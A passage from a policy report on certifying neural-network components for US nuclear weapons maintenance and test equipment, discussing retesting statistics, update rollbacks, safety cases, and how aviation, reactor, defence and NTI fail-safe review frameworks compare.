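The entries on processors and rebuilds follow Department of the Air Force rules, and the others are suggestions. A new component supplier may not trigger any software rule, because the software stays the same, but it can make the network's test results irrelevant.

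Retesting can mislead if the developer keeps retraining until a version passes. Suppose ten successive versions each miss 1 faulty component in 100. Each has a 5% chance of passing a test on 299 faulty components. Even if every test uses new components, at least one of the ten versions has about a 40% chance of passing. The developer should therefore declare every version it has submitted, and the checkers should take the number of versions into account when they judge the result.

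Rolling back an update works only if the old weights are still compatible with the current sensors and hardware. A rollback does not catch faulty components that the new version has already passed. The test set should record which version checked each component, so that technicians can find and retest the affected ones.

The old version may be unsafe if the update was meant to correct a fault in it. An attacker could exploit this by reinstalling the old file, which still has a valid signature. The test set should therefore accept an older version only when an authorised person orders it. If neither version is trustworthy, the test set can use fixed limits until the office certifies a replacement.

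### Certification and the pace of releases

Williams wants the NNSA to keep up with industry and said at an event covered by FedScoop that the government can no longer have "a five- to seven-year procurement cycle". Reese and colleagues' release dates for OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. If an office had chosen GPT-2 when OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and taken five years to field it, the office would have finished almost a year after GPT-4 appeared. GPT-4 came only four months after GPT-3.5. At that rate, a vendor would release about two more models while its staff spent most of a year installing the first.

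Williams's argument is persuasive for design tools whose outputs engineers check by other means, but much weaker for a certified component with a narrow task. The test set's neural network needs retraining when the components or their faults change, not when a new language model is released.

Frequent updates can cause problems even for tools. Williams favours cloud services because they keep pace with industry, but if a vendor replaces a model, the office can no longer rely on the error rates it measured for the old one. An office that uses a model to match requirements with tests should keep the same version until the work is done, and the contract should prevent the vendor from changing it without notice.

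The continuous delivery rules described earlier allow a combination of slow and fast updates. If the network's score goes only to a planner who orders spare parts, the network could run in separate software and receive new weights every month. Under the Department of the Air Force's rules, the certified test set would send readings to that software without waiting for a request, and accept nothing in return. The independent checkers would review the release process beforehand. If the automated regression tests took too long, the office would have to add resources instead of cutting tests.

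Those regression tests focus on the connection with the critical software. They could show that new weights had not disturbed the test set, but the office would need separate tests to check that the planner was still ordering the right parts, since a shortage of parts could ground aircraft without violating any surety standard.

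## Building and reviewing the safety case

Tests, proofs, monitors and supply records each provide only part of the evidence that a learned component is safe enough. A safety case combines them in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, the evidence for each claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For the test set, one claim might be that it never accepts a component with a supply voltage below 26 volts, and the evidence might be a mathematical proof about the network. The argument then has to cover why the proof also holds for the program on the real processor, and what happens to readings outside the range of the proof.

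A sponsor can easily leave out the argument because the evidence looks convincing without it. Writing the argument down gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. If someone changes the compiler, the reviewer can also see which claims depended on the old one.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this approach for AI throughout the US Department of Defense. The developer's main claim is that the system will do its job within a defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The developer divides this into narrower claims and decides, before the main tests, what evidence each claim needs and on what basis reviewers will accept it. A developer who waited for the results could choose claims to fit them. An Air Force programme office could organise its Nuclear Surety Evaluation in the same way.

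### A safety case for a maintenance model

Suppose the relay station described earlier adopts a model that uses sensor data to list the components likely to fail soon. Technicians inspect every listed component and keep inspecting all the others on a fixed schedule. The safety case's main claim is that the model, used this way, reduces breakdowns and creates no new danger to the station's mission.

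| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot control equipment or send messages | A wiring diagram, and a failed attempt by independent testers to send a command from the model's computer | An upgrade that connects the model to other systems |
| The model lists most components that are about to fail | It listed 48 of 60 components that later failed, none of them used in training | New equipment that fails in new ways |
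| Technicians notice when the model stops working properly | Unannounced tests with a frozen or wrong list | Staff turnover |
| Technicians inspect unlisted components as carefully as before | Inspection records, and worn parts that evaluators plant among the unlisted components | Budget cuts, or growing trust in the model |

The last claim is the most likely to fail. Suppose scheduled inspections used to catch 90% of failing components in time, so the station missed 10%. The model catches 80%. If the technicians do as well as before on the remaining 20%, the station now misses only 2%. If they become less careful and catch only half of those, the station misses 10%, the same as before. If a manager cancels the scheduled inspections to save money, the station misses 20%, twice as many as before. Even the 2% may be optimistic, because the faults the model misses may also be hard for people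 to see.

Testers can check the wiring in an afternoon, but the last claim depends on how people behave over years. The safety case should therefore state in advance what would make the office withdraw the claim. For example, the office could reopen the case if technicians complete fewer than 95% of scheduled inspections in any quarter or miss two planted faults in a row.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The technicians inspect every component on the model's list, but only the scheduled inspections verify that the model was right to leave the others off. If those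 inspections were cancelled, the tool would need qualification.

### What civil aviation accepts

Aircraft developers give each item of hardware or software an assurance level from A to E, according to how much harm its failure could cause. Level A is for items whose failure could be catastrophic, and level B is for the next most serious. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from March 2024, initially rules out learned items at levels A and B. It limits unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, to level D. That limit would probably apply to an anomaly detector that learns only from normal readings.

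EASA says it set the limits because there is little operating experience with its guidance and no accepted method yet of showing compliance with some of the hardest objectives. Aircraft developers can often assign an item a lower level if an independent item protects against its failure, but EASA does not currently allow this within the learned part of a system. On a straightforward reading, adding a run-time monitor would not be enough to make a neural network acceptable in a level A function.

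The concept paper is not binding, but EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* reports that certification projects were already using the agency's first two concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements EASA sets for unusual designs.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to implement the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. According to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the first proposal does not allow a system to keep learning in operation. Developers have to retrain models offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented process.

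The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that people must remain the only decision-makers. EASA's draft (2026), by contrast, explores advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Comments on it closed in August 2026.

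The aviation industry's standard for machine learning, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is still unfinished. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, expected to publish it in June 2026. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), EUROCAE's website still listed it as a draft on 2 October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives June 2027 as the target for supporting information and a gap analysis on reinforcement learning. For now, a sponsor can therefore claim compliance only with a draft.

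*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that the standard follows a W-shaped process. The first V covers the design and validation of the model, and the second covers its implementation and verification on the target hardware. For the test set, the second V would include showing that the C program gives the same judgements on its processor as the trained network did on the developer's computer. The standard builds on existing aviation guidelines for software and hardware, and its developers expect regulators to accept it as a means of compliance.

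American certifiers have similar difficulties. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such applications with confidence.

### Reactors and general military frameworks

In 2024, the civil nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper on AI. It offers principles for developers and regulators, with particular emphasis on how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. It does not approve or ban any class of learned component, and it covers civil facilities, not weapons.

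Kapusta and colleagues, from the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and two research organisations, propose a three-phase framework for the department. Developers prepare the claims, establish them through repeated assessments, and maintain them after the system enters service. Retraining, incidents and newly discovered risks can return a system to an earlier phase.

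The framework's main benefit is that it brings separate reviews together. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose mechanical parts satisfy a safety board and whose software passes a penetration test. Neither the board nor the testers check whether manipulated sensor data could make the robot move dangerously, so they miss that weakness.

But the framework sets no limit on acceptable risk and does not prescribe test methods or roles. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim and accept the case for it, so the result depends heavily on who those stakeholders are. In nuclear certification, the surety standards and the Safety Center would have to provide the limits and the independent judgement. Kapusta and colleagues also acknowledge that programmes need more detailed guidance before they can apply the framework.

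JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies across defence and is not a standard for certifying nuclear weapons. Kapusta and colleagues do not mention nuclear weapons. A sponsor should therefore not present compliance with either document as evidence of nuclear surety.

| Framework | A model whose advice people check | A learned part whose failure could be catastrophic |
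|---|---|---|
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Can be acceptable if the developer meets the objectives | Not accepted for now |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Undecided until publication | Undecided until publication |
| The reactor regulators' 2024 paper | Principles only | Principles only |
| Kapusta and colleagues' framework | Acceptable if the stakeholders accept the case | No special rule |

### What carries over to nuclear weapons

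Aviation regulators' methods for assessing AI apply to nuclear certification better than their decisions about what to permit. Like an aviation regulator, a nuclear certifier can ask a developer to define the operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, and keep the model fixed in service. Classifying components by the consequences of failure also makes sense in both fields. EASA requires a security assessment too, but the NSCCA goes further by covering possible sabotage by the developer.

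Aviation's accident limit should not be treated as equivalent to the nuclear surety limit, even though both are stated as one in a billion. The usual rule for large airliners is that a failure that could be catastrophic must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The surety limit for a premature detonation in normal environments is one in a billion over a weapon's whole lifetime. For a lifetime of 30 years, or about 263,000 hours, that averages roughly 4 in a million billion per hour, which is about 260,000 times stricter than the airliner limit. Neither limit applies directly to a single learned component.

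Aviation also collects operating data much faster. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours in a year with a new component and it never fails, those 3 million hours would support a failure rate of at most one in a million per hour, at 95% confidence. Even if one type of nuclear weapon had been through 30 accidents without a nuclear yield, that record alone would only support a probability of at most about 1 in 10 per accident, whereas the limit is one in a million.

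EASA plans to revisit its limits as experience grows, so developers can start with less critical functions and use the operating record to argue for more critical ones. A nuclear programme office could do this for the maintenance model, which runs under ordinary conditions every day, but not for a component that has to work in a fire or a crash, because years of ordinary service provide almost no data about those conditions.

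EASA's limits are therefore a useful benchmark. EASA has much more operating data than a nuclear certifier and does not yet accept learned items in the most critical aircraft functions, so a nuclear certifier needs an unusually good reason to accept one in the path of a critical signal. EASA's limits apply to networks of every size, and a sponsor could fairly argue that a very small network may have better evidence than EASA had in mind if it came with a proof of every property on which safety depended. Most useful networks would not have such a proof.

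### A common framework and new members for the council

A safety case usually covers one proposed system. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* argues that the government also needs a common way to compare AI risks across the nuclear enterprise. The NNSA, Strategic Command, DARPA, and the Pentagon's offices for policy and for nuclear deterrence would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

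The Federation of American Scientists wants stricter oversight of AI in systems whose failure could lead to escalation, such as early warning, than of models of warhead ageing. Tests would measure how often a generative model presents false information as fact, how readily operators defer to it, and how both the model and its operators respond to attacks. Operators would take the tests in conditions close to real use, including when tired, distracted or under pressure. The results would be more informative than those from experiments on cadets classifying aircraft.

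A common framework could still become a checklist that treats different systems the same way. With five organisations writing it and two applying it, each might leave a difficult refusal to another. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has expertise in AI testing, but it also has an interest in getting AI into service, and faster deployment is a stated aim of the framework its staff helped write. The Federation also leaves open how the new assessment would relate to existing nuclear certification. An office could receive two verdicts on the same system, so the framework should state that it cannot replace or overrule a certification decision.

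The memo's other proposal is for DARPA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, as full members or on a subcommittee. The council endorses military requirements and approves trade-offs, so its members could raise an AI risk before a programme commits to a design, when changes would usually cost less than they would later.

But adding seats would not necessarily improve the council's judgement, and the council does not examine individual neural networks. A technical subcommittee seems better. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the law does not set the council's subcommittees, so the council could create one without waiting for Congress.

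The urgency of this is also debatable. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense for now, although work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. That weakens the case for creating a new structure in a hurry, but gives the department time to agree on tests before programmes depend on particular systems.

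### AI-informed fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, proposes a broader check, the fail-safe review. This is an independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems to find ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for a new generation of these reviews that takes account of AI.

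She argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that testing can adequately validate a technology. She also points to AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Much of this AI falls outside the Air Force's software manual, and reviewers using a framework that assesses proposed systems could miss it if nobody submits it as a nuclear system. A review team that can follow information across organisational boundaries would be more likely to find it.

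A country can also carry out a fail-safe review without negotiating with anyone, as NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* notes. This is a political advantage because a government that will not discuss its command systems with a rival can still look for weaknesses in them.

In the defence act for fiscal 2022, the US Congress required an independent review whose scope included nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack, according to NTI. The review ended in 2024 and was the first in more than 30 years. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) argues for regular reviews. Since AI models can change within months, reviewers should probably also reopen part of a review when a major new use of AI begins.

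Secrecy is a serious objection. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear failsafe review* expected the American review to be published in summer 2024, but NTI reports only that the reviewers finished it that year and that Congress received a briefing. A public list of weaknesses would help attackers. But if everything stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government corrected anything, and other countries have little reason to be reassured. The reviewers could keep the weaknesses classified but publish their questions, the kinds of AI use they examined, and how many of their recommendations the government has carried out.

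Finding qualified reviewers may be harder. NTI acknowledges that people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. Murphy took a group of nuclear policy specialists to meet AI developers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and in *Two Black Boxes* also stresses the need for shared knowledge. The few people who know both fields and hold the necessary clearances probably work for a laboratory, a contractor or the programme under review, so a government may have to choose between expert reviewers and independent ones. Pairing AI testers from outside the programme with experienced nuclear operators would help, but both would need enough time and access to learn how the system works.
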